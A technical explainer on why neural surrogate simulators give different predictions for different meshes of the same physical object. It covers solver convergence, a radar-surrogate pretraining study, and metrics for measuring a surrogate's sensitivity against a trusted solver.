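# Why neural surrogate simulators fail when the same physical input is represented differently, and how the failure is measured

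## Solvers, surrogates and input changes that leave the physics alone

Engineers and scientists compute airflow, heat flow, mechanical stress and radar echoes with solvers, which are programs that approximate the solution of the governing equations by a numerical method of known accuracy. A neural surrogate simulator, or surrogate, is a neural network that learns from a solver's output to predict that output directly. In *Ground-Wing*, Cenzato, Karch and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 770 simulations of the air around a racing-car wing close to the ground, each of which occupied 320 processor cores for about 560 seconds. Surrogates are appealing because, once trained, they are much faster, since they skip the iterative calculation that takes up this time.

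Both kinds of program receive the wing as a finite list of numbers, and many different lists describe the same wing. A designer can represent its surface with a few thousand triangles or a million, number the corners in any order and put the origin of the coordinates anywhere. These choices don't affect the physical airflow, and a good solver gives nearly the same lift for every version once its mesh is fine enough, but a surrogate may give noticeably different values.

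### From equation to solver to surrogate

Take a thin metal rod of length 1 whose ends sit in ice water at temperature zero, with a heater that supplies heat f(x) at position x. In suitable units the steady temperature u(x) satisfies −u″(x) = f(x), with u = 0 at both ends. This is the Poisson equation in one dimension. A computer cannot store the temperature at every point of the rod, so the solver discretizes the problem: it keeps the temperatures u_1, u_2, u_3 and so on at points a distance h apart, and replaces the second derivative with a difference between neighbors:

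(u_{i−1} − 2u_i + u_{i+1}) / h² = −f_i

Rearranged, the equation makes each temperature the average of its two neighbors plus h²f_i/2 for the local heating. One such equation per point gives a system of linear equations, and the solver works it out either directly or by repeated correction of a first guess. For the heating pattern f(x) = π² sin(πx) the exact solution is sin(πx), so the middle of the rod has a temperature of exactly 1. The scheme gives these values:

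| Spacing h | Computed temperature at the middle | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.0530 | 0.0530 |
| 1/8 | 1.0130 | 0.0130 |
| 1/16 | 1.0032 | 0.0032 |

Each halving of the spacing cuts the error to about a quarter. *Compute-optimal data scaling for neural surrogates via multi-fidelity training* (Setinek, Paischer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scheme as a test problem in one, two and three dimensions, where the error falls as 1/N² for N points in each direction.

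The error in the table is discretization error, the difference between a numerical result on a finite mesh and the exact solution of the equations. *Grid Convergence for Turbulent Flows* (Diskin, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) separates it from modeling error and iterative error. Modeling error is the difference between the equations and the real flow. Iterative error remains when the solver stops before it has fully solved the discrete equations. Refining the mesh reduces only discretization error.

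To build a surrogate for the rod, one would draw some thousands of heating patterns at random, run the solver on each and store the results. The surrogate, S_θ, is a function with a large number of adjustable weights θ. Training feeds it heating patterns in small batches, compares its predictions with the solver's temperatures at the N grid points, and changes the weights so as to lower the mean squared difference:

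(1/N) Σ_i (S_θ(f)_i − u_i)²

Setinek and colleagues train their Poisson surrogates in this way for 20,000 steps of 20 samples each, on a grid of 64 points per direction. For problems on irregular meshes, they instead minimize the relative L2 error, which is the root-mean-square size of the error divided by that of the true field. The "true" field is the solver's output, so the surrogate also learns the solver's errors. For example, a surrogate that learned perfectly from the coarsest rod in the table would predict 1.053 at the middle of the rod.

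### Three families of surrogate

In two or three dimensions, the row of points usually becomes a mesh, a set of vertices joined by edges into triangles, tetrahedra or other cells. Engineers often use two meshes, a geometry mesh that describes the object's surface and a simulation mesh, generally much finer, on which the solver computes. For each wing in Ground-Wing, the published simulation results cover about 1.2 million cells on the surface and 28 million in the surrounding air.

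Graph networks operate on a mesh or a similar graph. Each vertex becomes a node with a short list of numbers, such as its position and the direction the surface faces. In message passing, every node repeatedly combines its numbers with those of its neighbors through a small learned function, so after ten rounds information has traveled ten edges. One of the models Cenzato and colleagues tested, X-MeshGraphNet, builds a graph of 40,000 nodes from the wing surface. They had to filter out edges that would have carried information straight through the thin parts of the wing.

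A neural operator is a network that maps functions to functions and accepts inputs sampled at any resolution. The Fourier neural operator, a widely used example, works on a regular grid. Its layers split the field into waves, multiply a fixed number of the longest waves by learned weights and add the waves together again. *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning* (Berner, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues, 2025) states the design goal that predictions from two samplings of one function should differ only by an error that vanishes as the samplings become finer. This design property does not guarantee that a trained model has small errors on the grids people use.

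Transformers on point clouds don't use edges. Each point takes a weighted average of information from other points, with weights that depend on the data at the points. This operation is called attention. If every point attends to every other, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of points, so large models are designed to reduce it. AB-UPT, the most accurate of the six models in the Ground-Wing benchmark, attends only to a small subset of anchor points, and in that benchmark it used 16,384 surface points at a time. Many transformers also accept query points, which are locations where the user wants a value. These need not coincide with the points that describe the object.

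The labels "graph network", "transformer" and "neural operator" overlap. Cenzato and colleagues call AB-UPT a transformer-based neural operator, and Berner and colleagues show how to turn graph networks and transformers into neural operators with modest changes to their layers.

### Representation changes, and three kinds of jitter

A representation change alters how an input is encoded but leaves the physical problem the same. It may change the number of triangles in a mesh, the order in which a file lists them, or the mesh topology, which here means how the surface is divided into vertices and faces, not its shape. Two meshes of one surface can have the same number of triangles but place their points differently and connect them differently, as *ariaDNE* (2019) points out in a study of a measure of surface shape. That study made 70 different meshes of each of its tooth surfaces to check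 that the measure stayed roughly constant. Such differences arise in ordinary engineering work. *Reducing the Sensitivity of Neural Physics Simulators to Mesh Topology via Pretraining* (Vaska, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a flat plane, which typically has fewer triangles in a design program than in a simulation.

Changing the coordinate frame also leaves the physics unchanged, provided that everything in the input rotates together. Rotating a wing and the oncoming wind by the same angle gives the same flow seen from another direction, but rotating only the wing changes its angle to the wind and therefore its lift.

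Vertex jitter, a small random displacement of mesh vertices, may or may not change the physical shape. Suppose a cube stands in a wind tunnel, and one vertex of its geometry mesh lies in the middle of a flat face. Sliding that vertex a millimeter within the face changes the triangles around it but not the cube's shape, as long as no triangles fold over each other. Only the representation changes, so the correct answer stays the same. On a curved body this holds only approximately, because flat triangles never quite match the surface, and moving a vertex along it slightly alters the faceted shape.

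Pulling the same vertex a millimeter out of the face gives the cube a bump, which changes the physical problem. A solver should then give a different answer, and a surrogate that gave the old answer would be wrong, if only slightly. How much a small bump matters depends on the physics, and in radar it can matter a great deal. Vaska and colleagues show an object whose simulated radar response changes markedly after scaling and vertex jitter, which is why their controlled experiment varies the triangles while keeping the shapes fixed.

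Jitter can also be applied to the simulation mesh. Moving a mesh point that lies in the air some distance from the cube changes where the solver stores its values, but not the cube or the wind. The solver's result shifts by an amount bounded by its discretization error. The move cannot affect a surrogate that takes only the cube's surface as input, but it may strongly affect one that takes the simulation mesh.

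### What "the solver tolerates it" means

The claim that solvers tolerate representation changes has a precise content. A numerical method is consistent if its discrete equations approach the differential equation as the spacing h shrinks. It is stable if errors that enter the calculation do not grow without bound as the mesh becomes finer. For well-posed linear problems, a method with both properties converges to the exact solution u. If it has order p, its error is at most a constant times h^p. Two meshes of the same object, with spacings h and h′, then give answers that satisfy

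|u_h − u_h′| ≤ |u_h − u| + |u − u_h′| ≤ C h^p + C′ h′^p

so the difference between them is O(h^p + h′^p). The constants C and C′ may differ, since one mesh can be better shaped than the other. In the rod, where p = 2, the two finer grids give 1.0130 and 1.0032. These differ by 0.0097, less than the sum of their errors, 0.0162.

The inequality guarantees that users can make the results from two meshes agree by refining both, but not that any two particular meshes agree to a useful accuracy. The order p determines how quickly the disagreement shrinks, and users can estimate it without knowing the exact solution. *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, an NPARC Alliance tutorial hosted by NASA, does this for an air inlet on three grids, each with half the spacing of the one before. The computed pressure recovery is 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The second change is 3.45 times smaller than the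 first, which gives p = log₂ 3.45, or about 1.79, against a theoretical value of 2. Extrapolating to zero spacing gives 0.97130, with an estimated error band of about 0.1% for the finest grid.

A trained surrogate has no such guarantee by default. Training lowers its average error on the training examples, but this doesn't limit how much its predictions can differ between two meshes of the same object. Refining the input mesh may bring the predictions closer together or push them further apart. Berner and colleagues warn that a network without the neural-operator design can overfit to the discretization of its training data. That design is meant to make predictions from different samplings converge, but the answer they converge to can still be wrong.

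Setinek and colleagues showed that a surrogate's accuracy setting can behave differently from a solver's. They trained a surrogate on simulations of a stretched elastic sheet, with an extra input stating how accurate each simulation was. As they raised this setting, the surrogate's error fell along with the solver's, then leveled off near the top of the training range. Beyond that range the surrogate's error rose, whereas a solver would have become more accurate. The setting represented the number of solver iterations, so the experiment is analogous to mesh refinement but doesn't test it directly.

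### How far the tolerance extends

Measured convergence is often slower and less regular than in the rod example. Setinek and colleagues simulated two-dimensional airfoils on meshes of 5,200 to 212,000 nodes, using equations for the time-averaged turbulent flow. Averaged over the pressure and velocity fields, the error fell as about N^-1.04, where N is the number of nodes. This matches a second-order method, because N grows as 1/h² in two dimensions. If the rate holds across the whole range, the error on the finest mesh is about 47 times smaller than on the coarsest. The lift coefficient converged at a similar rate, but the drag coefficient converged much more slowly, so two meshes that give similar flow fields and lift may still give different drag.

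Convergence also depends on the chosen quantity in solid mechanics. For a loaded steel plate with holes, theory predicts that the displacement error falls as 1/N, where N is the number of nodes. Stress depends on derivatives of the displacement, and its error fell only as N^-0.68 in the simulations of Setinek and colleagues. Halving the stress error therefore takes about 2.8 times as many nodes, compared with a little under twice as many for the airfoil fields. Any claim that a solver tolerates a mesh should therefore specify the output and the accuracy it needs.

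The usual orders of convergence assume a smooth solution, so they can fail when a shape has sharp edges. Diskin and colleagues computed the flow around a standard airfoil, the NACA 0012, with three established solvers and three families of grids. The solutions appeared to approach a common limit at different rates, but even the finest grids, with about 15 million unknowns, were too coarse to establish the order of convergence. In an earlier attempt with about a million unknowns, the lift had risen as the grid became finer and then dropped on the finest grid. Resolution near the sharp trailing edge mattered more than the differences between discretization schemes. For pure diffusion around such an edge, Diskin and colleagues give an order of only 0.5 for the largest error at any point under uniform refinement, so halving the grid spacing reduces that error by less than a third.

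Engineers settle for a mesh that is accurate enough. For the Ground-Wing dataset, Cenzato and colleagues varied the base cell size of their mesh and chose a version with 28 million cells, whose lift and drag were within 1% of those from a mesh of 77 million. They accepted the difference so that they could run more simulations. They also raised the number of thin cell layers next to the wing from 5 to 20, which changed the lift and drag coefficients by only 0.6% each. These are good results for an industrial flow, but lift and drag are sums over the whole surface, in which local errors of opposite sign can cancel. Agreement within 1% on lift therefore does not imply agreement within 1% on the pressure at every point. The 1% difference is also present in the training data of any surrogate that learns from Ground-Wing.

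Some meshes make a solver fail. Cenzato and colleagues note that surfaces from a design program must be perfectly watertight for a simulation to give meaningful results. In their simulations of elastic sheets, Setinek and colleagues restricted the loads mainly to stretching, because compression could turn mesh cells inside out. Refining a mesh can also cause failure. For heat that spreads along the rod over time, the simplest explicit scheme is stable only if the time step is at most h²/2, so halving the spacing h without shortening the time step may make the computed temperatures grow without limit. These failures are often easy to spot, since the solver stops or its values become absurd. A surrogate, however, returns a prediction for any input in the right format, and a bad prediction can look as smooth as a good one.

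### Distribution shift

Much of the trouble with surrogates is due to distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it is given in use. A network trained on one range of wing shapes may predict poorly for shapes outside it. Cenzato and colleagues test for this with 80 simulations of wings whose cross-sections do not appear in the training set. Both the shape and the correct answer are new in these tests. A solver has no training set, so this kind of shift does not apply to it, although a new shape may well need a new mesh.

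Changing how an input is represented can cause a distribution shift even when the physics stays the same. A design program can describe a box with twelve triangles. If a surrogate trained only on boxes in that form receives one of them as ten thousand triangles, the input is unlike anything in its training set, even though the box and the correct answer have not changed.

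## A controlled test with the same shapes in different triangles

Vaska and colleagues trained neural-network radar surrogates on simple triangle meshes of cubes, cylinders and spheres, then tested them on the same kinds of solid divided into triangles in other ways. A graph network's mean squared error rose from 61.2 on the simple meshes to 175.4 on the others.

### Why radar suits the test

A radar sends out radio waves and records the echo. The surrogates predict a range profile, a list of echo strengths at successive distances. The task comes from Kohler, Vaska and colleagues (2023), in *Symmetric Models for Radar Response Modeling*, who computed the profiles with physical optics, an approximation for waves that are short compared with the object. Gordon (1984), in *Two Methods for Calculating the Physical Optics Field*, gives the echo from a surface S, apart from its weakening with distance,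 as

J = (1/λ) ∫_S exp(4πi ω·x/λ) (ω·n) dA

Here λ is the wavelength, x a point on the part of the surface that the radar illuminates, ω a unit vector pointing toward the radar, and n the direction the surface faces. The integral adds up contributions from every patch. Cutting a flat face into more triangles splits the sum into more terms but leaves the total unchanged.

Small changes of shape alter the phase in the exponential. If a patch moves toward the radar by a distance δ, the phase of its echo changes by 4πδ/λ. Kohler and colleagues simulated a radar centered on 3 GHz, with a wavelength of about 10 cm, so a shift of 2.5 cm reverses the sign of the patch's contribution, and echoes that reinforced each other may cancel.

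This sensitivity rules out the easy remedy of training on randomly stretched and jittered meshes. Developers often do this for networks that recognize objects, because a slightly dented chair is still a chair. For radar, as Vaska and colleagues point out, each altered mesh would need a new simulation to supply the correct answer, and simulation is often already the bottleneck.

### Changing the triangles but not the shape

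Earlier results had suggested a problem with meshes. Kohler and colleagues trained a graph network on pyramids and cylinders with about 20 nodes each, then tested it on stacks of truncated cones with about 250 nodes. Its error was infinite, compared with 0.101 for the same kind of network trained on the stacks. They suspected that the difference in graph size caused the failure, but the shapes had changed too, so the test could not separate the two possible causes.

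Vaska and colleagues built a dataset called Basic Shapes (different from Kohler and colleagues' earlier dataset of the same name) to separate the effects of shape and mesh. It contains 1,000 cubes, 1,000 cylinders and 1,000 spheres, each stretched by random amounts along its axes. Every object has one simple mesh, taken from the default shapes in the 3D modeling program Blender, and 99 complex ones. Of the 300,000 meshes, 90% are for training and 10% for testing.

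Two Blender operations produce most of the variety. A loop cut splits a ring of faces into parallel rings, according to Blender's *Loop Cut and Slide*. For example, one cut around a box turns its four side faces into eight. Decimation removes faces in a partly random pattern. It can cause what Blender's *Decimate Modifier* calls "minimal shape changes", so Vaska and colleagues chose the amount of decimation carefully to preserve the shape. For cylinders and spheres, they also varied the number of vertices that define the curve, which affects how their results should be interpreted.

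### The surrogates and their training

In each surrogate, a face embedding network turns every triangle into a list of numbers, an aggregation network (a transformer) combines these lists into one for the whole mesh, and a decoder turns the combined list into a radar response. The surrogate receives every mesh at a standard size, so the decoder also receives a size category. This design does not guarantee that two meshes of the same cube produce the same combined list.

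Vaska and colleagues compared three ways of embedding the faces:

- The direct method uses only the triangle's own geometry, such as its vertex positions and the direction it faces.
- The graph method also passes information between neighboring triangles. It comes from Siddiqui, Alliegro and colleagues (2023), in *MeshGPT*, a system that generates 3D meshes.
- The token method, also from MeshGPT, goes on to replace the graph network's output with entries from a learned codebook, much as a paint shop might match any color to a mixture of stock colors.

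Most of the surrogates trained only on simple meshes, for 50 passes through the data. Some were first pretrained, meaning they trained on a related task with more data, in this case 20,789 everyday objects from ShapeNet. The pretraining task was either classification, where the network learned to name the type of object, or autoencoding, where it learned to compress a mesh and rebuild it. The autoencoder by Siddiqui and colleagues predicts the coordinates of every triangle's corners, with each coordinate rounded to one of 128 values. Neither task needed radar simulations, so ordinary mesh augmentation was safe.

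For comparison, Vaska and colleagues also trained each type of surrogate on all the meshes, simple and complex, for five passes. They call this the ideal case because such mesh variants are typically unavailable. This seems too pessimistic for flat-sided objects, because the old simulation result still applies to the new triangles.

### Results

Simple MSE is the surrogate's mean squared error against the solver's response on simple meshes, and complex MSE is the same error on complex meshes. Variation MSE is the mean squared difference between the surrogate's predictions for the simple and complex meshes of one object. Lower is better for all three scores, but a surrogate can also get a low variation MSE by predicting the same response for every input.

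| Embedding | Pretraining | Radar training | Simple MSE | Complex MSE | Variation MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | All meshes | 66.43 | 67.8 | 2.716 |
| Graph | None | All meshes | 66.9 | 66.8 | 1.2 |
| Token | None | All meshes | 90.5 | 90.5 | 5.8 |
| Direct | None | Simple only | 159.3 | 192.5 | Collapsed |
| Graph | None | Simple only | 61.2 | 175.4 | 216.6 |
| Token | None | Simple only | 75.4 | 200.4 | 321.3 |
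| Direct | Classification | Simple only | 217.2 | 217.2 | Collapsed |
| Graph | Classification | Simple only | 180.3 | 233.9 | 289.7 |
| Token | Classification | Simple only | 75.61 | 215.2 | 178.2 |
| Graph | Autoencoder | Simple only | 58.2 | 164.1 | 125.6 |
| Token | Autoencoder | Simple only | 65.3 | 176.3 | 143.1 |

The graph network without pretraining shows the failure most clearly. After taking square roots, its typical error on simple meshes is about 7.8, but switching to a complex mesh of the same object changes its prediction by about 14.7. Training on all the meshes reduces that change to about 1.1, though it slightly raises the error on simple meshes. The network can learn to make nearly the same prediction for different meshes of the same object, but it doesn't learn this from simple meshes alone.

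This comparison isn't perfectly even, because the surrogates in the ideal case trained on 100 times as many meshes for a tenth as many passes, and so processed about ten times as many examples. But extra training in general should help on simple meshes too, and the graph network's error there was no lower.

Vaska and colleagues report that two of the direct surrogates collapsed to a single radar response, and they omit those surrogates' variation scores as misleading. A surrogate with constant output has the same error on every mesh of an object. The direct surrogate with classification pretraining fits this exactly, with an error of 217.2 on both simple and complex meshes. The one without pretraining has errors of 159.3 and 192.5, so its output must have changed at least a little between the two kinds of mesh, and "nearly constant" would be a safer description of it.

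The collapsed surrogate, which gives the same response to every input, is a rough baseline for the graph network. Without pretraining, the graph network's error is 72% below this baseline on simple meshes but only 19% below it on complex meshes. On complex meshes, the error is 24% below the baseline with autoencoder pretraining and above it with classification pretraining.

### What pretraining changed

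Autoencoder pretraining cut the graph network's variation by 42%, from 216.6 to 125.6, but its error on complex meshes by only 6%, from 175.4 to 164.1. It cut the token surrogate's variation by 55% and its error on complex meshes by 12%. Compared with the graph network trained on all meshes, even the best pretrained surrogate has about 2.5 times the error on complex meshes and about 100 times the variation.

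With pretraining, the graph network's predictions on simple and complex meshes were much closer together because its mistakes on the two kinds of mesh were more similar, though they were nearly as large as before. The three scores determine how similar the mistakes are, because the variation equals the simple error plus the complex error, minus twice the average product of the two errors. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the similarity is about 0.10 without pretraining and 0.49 with it.

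Classification pretraining reduced the token surrogate's variation from 321.3 to 178.2, while the surrogate's error on complex meshes rose from 200.4 to 215.2. Judged by variation alone, this would have looked like an improvement.

Vaska and colleagues suggest that autoencoder pretraining helps because rebuilding a mesh depends on local geometry, which also matters for radar, and because the network trains on many more meshes. The additional meshes can't be the whole explanation, since classification pretraining also used ShapeNet but nearly tripled the graph network's error on simple meshes. The pretraining task seems to matter too, because a network can recognize a chair without keeping track of where each surface lies but needs that information to rebuild it.

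However, to rebuild a particular mesh, the network must retain information about how the surface is divided into triangles, which a radar surrogate should discard. This may be why so much variation remained. Among other improvements, Vaska and colleagues propose changing the pretraining loss to favor similar outputs for similar meshes.

### Doubts about the curved shapes

Vaska and colleagues say the simple and complex meshes have exactly the same underlying shape, which is plausible for the cubes but doubtful for the cylinders and spheres. In Blender, a cylinder's circular ends are polygons. Blender's *Mesh Primitives* lists the number of vertices around them as a setting, and changing that number changes the cylinder's shape.

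The change can be significant for radar. The largest gap between a circle of radius r and a regular n-sided polygon inscribed in it is r(1 − cos(π/n)). For a cylinder with a radius of half a meter, chosen only for illustration, the gap is 9.6 mm with 16 sides and 2.4 mm with 32. *Ray-Based Simulation of Scattering from Discretized Curved Bodies* (2026) puts the resulting phase error at about 2π times the gap divided by the wavelength. An echo crosses the gap twice, which doubles the error. At a wavelength of 10 cm, the error is about 69 degrees with 16 sides and 17 degrees with 32.

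Older radar studies found large effects of this kind. Gordon computed the echo from a sphere by adding up flat facets, with the results scaled so that the correct answer was 1. In one of the worst cases, the answer was 0.10 with 256 facets, 0.99 with 1,024 and 0.56 with 4,096. At other viewing angles the results varied much less. Miller, Andersh and Terzuoli (1993), in *The effect of target model facetization on RCS predictions*, found that the predictions of Xpatch, a radar simulation program, could vary dramatically with the number of flat facets. Gordon's method is exact for flat surfaces, so the problem doesn't arise for flat-sided objects.

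Vaska and colleagues define their scores using one reference response per object. If a complex cylinder has a different echo from the simple one, a surrogate that correctly predicted the difference would score worse. The low variation of the surrogates trained on all meshes doesn't show that the echoes are the same. If those surrogates learned from the same single response per object, they would have learned to treat the cylinders as identical even if their echoes differed.

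This seems unlikely to account for the whole effect. If the cubes contributed nothing to the graph network's variation of 216.6, the cylinders and spheres would have to average about 325. The error of the collapsed surrogate implies that the responses of two unrelated objects differ by at most about 434 on the same measure. Two versions of the same cylinder or sphere would therefore have to differ, on average, at least about three quarters as much as two unrelated objects. Some of the measured variation may well be legitimate, though. Separate scores for the cubes would show how much, but Vaska and colleagues report only the combined figures.

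### Single runs and a narrow task

Vaska and colleagues report one number per score, with no repeated runs or error bars. Training starts from random weights, so results can differ from run to run. In the earlier study by Kohler and colleagues, the transformer's error on their basic shapes was 0.76 with a spread of 0.335, while the graph network's spread rounded to zero. A 6% improvement from a single run is weak evidence that pretraining makes predictions on complex meshes more accurate. The fall in variation is more convincing because it is large and appears for both the graph and token surrogates. The difference between training on simple meshes and training on all meshes is even larger, and for these two surrogates the direct surrogate's collapse doesn't affect it.

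Vaska and colleagues do not specify whether they split the data 90/10 by object or by mesh. If they split it by mesh, the surrogates trained on everything would already have learned the test objects' responses from other meshes, and their scores would look better than they should.

The test also covers only surrogates trained on simple meshes and used on complex ones. It doesn't measure how much predictions differ between two complex meshes, or how a surrogate trained on complex meshes handles simple ones. All the objects are single convex solids, far simpler than a car or an aircraft. Vaska and colleagues expect better mesh embeddings for radar to carry over to other simulations in which local features matter, but they tested only radar.

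## Measuring sensitivity against a solver

The three scores that Vaska and colleagues used for radar work for any surrogate, as long as there is a trusted solver to compare it with. Let x₀ be the original representation of an object and x₁, …, x_n other representations of it. S(x) is the surrogate's prediction for x, G(x) is the solver's output, and MSE(a, b) is the mean squared difference between two lists of numbers. Then:

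- Original error = MSE(S(x₀), G(x₀))
- Variant error = (1/n) Σ MSE(S(x_c), G(x₀))
- Variation error = (1/n) Σ MSE(S(x_c), S(x₀))

Both sums run over the n variants. Suppose the solver's answer is (4, 2) and the surrogate makes these predictions:

| Representation | Prediction | MSE against the solver | MSE against the original prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4.5, 2) | 0.125 | 0 |
| Variant A | (5, 2) | 0.5 | 0.125 |
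| Variant B | (4, 3) | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Mean of A and B | | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The original error is 0.125, the variant error is 0.5 and the variation error is 0.375. Variants A and B are equally wrong, but B contributes five times as much to the variation error because its mistake is in a different number from the original's mistake.

Like a collapsed radar surrogate, one that always predicts (3, 3) has a variation error of zero, but its error is 1 on every representation. Variation therefore has to be read together with accuracy, and the square roots of the scores show how the two combine:

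√(variant error) ≤ √(original error) + √(variation error)

If a surrogate is accurate on the original representation and its predictions vary little between representations, it must be accurate on the variants too, at least on average. In the example, 0.71 is less than 0.35 + 0.61.

### Which answer to compare with

The variant error reuses the solver's old output G(x₀), which makes sense only if the variants leave the physics alone. Sun (2025), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, a paper revised in 2026, compares three measures for an input that changes from x to x′:

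- model against itself: ‖S(x′) − S(x)‖
- model against the old solver output: ‖S(x′) − G(x)‖
- model against the recomputed solver output: ‖S(x′) − G(x′)‖

The double bars stand for the overall size of a field. The heated rod from earlier illustrates how the measures differ. Turning its heater up by 10% raises the correct temperature at the middle from 1 to 1.1.

| Measure | Perfect surrogate, predicts 1.1 | Unresponsive surrogate, still predicts 1 |
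|---|---|---|
| Against itself | 0.1 | 0 |
| Against the old solver output | 0.1 | 0 |
| Against the recomputed solver output | 0 | 0.1 |

Only the recomputed comparison favors the right surrogate. The other two count a correct response to the heater as an error.

Under a pure representation change, the two comparisons with the solver nearly agree. They can differ by at most ‖G(x′) − G(x)‖, which was about 0.01 for the two finer grids of the rod. A difference of that size hardly matters for a surrogate with an error of 10%, but it does matter when the error is 1%. Reusing the old solver output saves a lot of computing. In one of Sun's timings for a two-dimensional flow, the solver took 1.84 seconds and the surrogate 0.019. For the curved radar targets, recomputing is safer because their shape may have changed slightly.

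Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StablePDENet*, use an identity that makes the same point. If e(x) = S(x) − G(x) is the surrogate's error, then

S(x′) − S(x) = [G(x′) − G(x)] + [e(x′) − e(x)]

When an input changes, the change in the surrogate's output equals the change in the solver's output plus the change in the surrogate's error. If only the representation changes, the solver's output stays almost the same, so nearly all of the change in the surrogate's output is error. Training a surrogate to keep its output constant when the physics changes would also suppress the real response.

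Huang and colleagues measured these quantities per unit of perturbation for four equations. They computed a new reference solution for every perturbed input and averaged the results over five training runs. One of their surrogates, PI-DeepONet, learns from the equations rather than from solver output. On the Poisson equation, its response was 9.72 when the true response was 0.0084, more than a thousand times too large. On the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a single frequency, PI-DeepONet's output changed by about the right amount (0.0140 against a true 0.0143) but in the wrong pattern. The difference between the two responses had a size of 0.0035, a quarter of the true response. A version trained for stability changed by 0.0128, which is further from the true amount, but the difference between its response and the true one was only about half as large as PI-DeepONet's.

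These perturbations were chosen specifically to make PI-DeepONet perform badly, so the comparison probably makes the other models look better than they are. It still shows that a surrogate's output can change by the right amount and be wrong.

### Average and worst-case sensitivity

An average over variants depends on which variants the evaluator picked. If 98 of 99 meshes are harmless and one ruins the prediction, the mean may look acceptable. The worst-case measure uses the maximum instead of the mean. In the small example above, the maximum is 0.625 and the mean is 0.375. Even the maximum covers only the variants tested, so it is a lower bound on the error that other variants could cause.

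For inputs that can change continuously, the worst case is the largest error over all perturbations δ up to some size ε. Its behavior for very small perturbations depends on the Jacobian of the model-solver error, J, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the error at output i changes with input j. It equals the surrogate's Jacobian minus the solver's, so J is small when the two respond alike, even if both respond strongly. To first order,

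e(x + δ) ≈ e(x) + Jδ

½‖e(x + δ)‖² ≈ ½‖e(x)‖² + (Jᵀe)·δ

Half the squared error can therefore grow at a rate of at most ‖Jᵀe‖ per unit of perturbation. Sun calls ‖Jᵀe‖ the Jacobian-error metric and prefers it to a more common measure, the largest singular value of J. The singular value gives the largest possible change in the error, including changes that do not add to the existing error.

The choice of metric can change which surrogate appears more robust. Sun trained a surrogate for Darcy flow, which describes fluid seeping through porous material, on perturbed inputs with recomputed solver outputs. After this training, the worst increase in loss that Sun found fell from 9.7 to 1.7 millionths, and the Jacobian-error metric fell by about a third. But the largest singular value rose by 85%, so the surrogate would have seemed less robust if judged by that metric alone.

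The Jacobian-error metric can also miss sensitivity. It is zero wherever the surrogate's error e is zero, even if the error grows quickly nearby. Derivatives also require changes that can be made arbitrarily small, such as sliding a vertex along a face. Splitting a triangle in two is not such a change, so for most changes of mesh topology one has to compare actual variants.

In Sun's most striking example, a surrogate for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow receives the early part of a simulated two-dimensional flow and predicts a later state. A perturbation of bounded size to the initial vorticity, the local spin of the fluid, raised the loss against the recomputed solver output from 34.82 to 263.9, a factor of about 7.6. The loss is not a relative error, so the ratio is easier to interpret than the two values. The perturbation changed the physical flow, and the surrogate failed to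 match the solver's new output. The example shows how fragile a surrogate can be, but it is not evidence about meshes, because Sun's perturbations change the values on a fixed grid.

A search for bad cases can miss them if it is guided by the wrong measure. On the Burgers equation, a simple model of a fluid that forms steep fronts, Sun increased the permitted perturbation eightfold. Searches that compared the model with itself or with the old solver output found inputs whose true average loss stayed at about 0.1, which would have made the surrogate look robust. The loss rose from 0.13 to 0.73 when the search used recomputed solver output. Even this search may not find the worst case. At the largest Navier–Stokes perturbation, it reached an average loss of 324.6, while a less complete version of it reached 329.9.

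### Tests across resolutions

A cross-resolution table has a row for each training grid and a column for each test grid. Entries where the two grids match give the surrogate's ordinary accuracy, and the rest give its accuracy on a different grid. *Imposing Boundary Conditions on Neural Operators via Learned Function Extensions* (2026) tests a surrogate that solves the Poisson equation on a circular domain from boundary values. The surrogate was trained with 669 boundary points. Its median relative L2 error was 0.68% when tested with 669 points, 8.37% with 286, and 3.15% with 1,004.

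Part of the rise at 286 points may be unavoidable, since a coarser list holds less information about the boundary values, and a solver would lose accuracy too. Lost information does not explain the rise at 1,004 points, where the surrogate received a more detailed description of the same problem. Its error rose more than fourfold, whereas a convergent solver would normally do better with the added detail. A modified network reduced the two errors to 3.11% and 1.44%.

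The results vary a lot between problems. *Neural Operator Processes for Probabilistic Operator Learning under Partial Observations* (2026) reports a surrogate for the Burgers equation with nearly the same error on coarse and fine grids, but on Darcy flow both surrogates it compares got worse on the finer grid. These surrogates work from scattered observations, so with a fixed number of observations, they see a smaller share of the points on a finer grid. The tables therefore include an extra setting in which the number of observations grows with the grid.

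Theory gives only limited help in predicting such tables. According to *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025), the error on a new grid has three sources: the limit on this class of network's accuracy, the discretization error of the training grid, and that of the test grid. Other work puts an upper bound on how much the error can differ between two resolutions. Zero-shot super-resolution is accurate prediction on a finer grid than any seen in training, without retraining. *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* (2026) points out that an upper bound cannot rule this out; doing so requires a lower bound on the error.

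An error spectrum shows how much of a surrogate's error lies in broad features and how much in fine ripples. For a field on a regular periodic grid, one subtracts the solver's output from the prediction and splits the difference into waves, whose squared sizes add up to the mean squared error. A grid of 64 points can represent waves of up to 32 cycles, while one of 256 points can represent up to 128. Suppose a surrogate trained on 64 points does worse on 256. If the extra error lies above 32 cycles, the surrogate is mispredicting fine detail that its training grid could not represent. Extra error below 32 cycles is more worrying, because it means that changing the grid has worsened predictions of features the surrogate had already learned. One possible cause is aliasing, where a high frequency appears as a lower one on a coarse grid.

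A stricter test asks whether the error falls at a known rate as the input grid becomes finer. One keeps the physical problem fixed, halves the spacing several times and compares each prediction with a very accurate solution. Even a well-behaved surrogate will not copy the solver's curve, because it also has an error that refinement cannot remove. Here is an invented case in which the two parts of the error have the same sign:

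| Spacing | Part that shrinks with the grid | Part that stays | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| h/2 | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| h/4 | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% |

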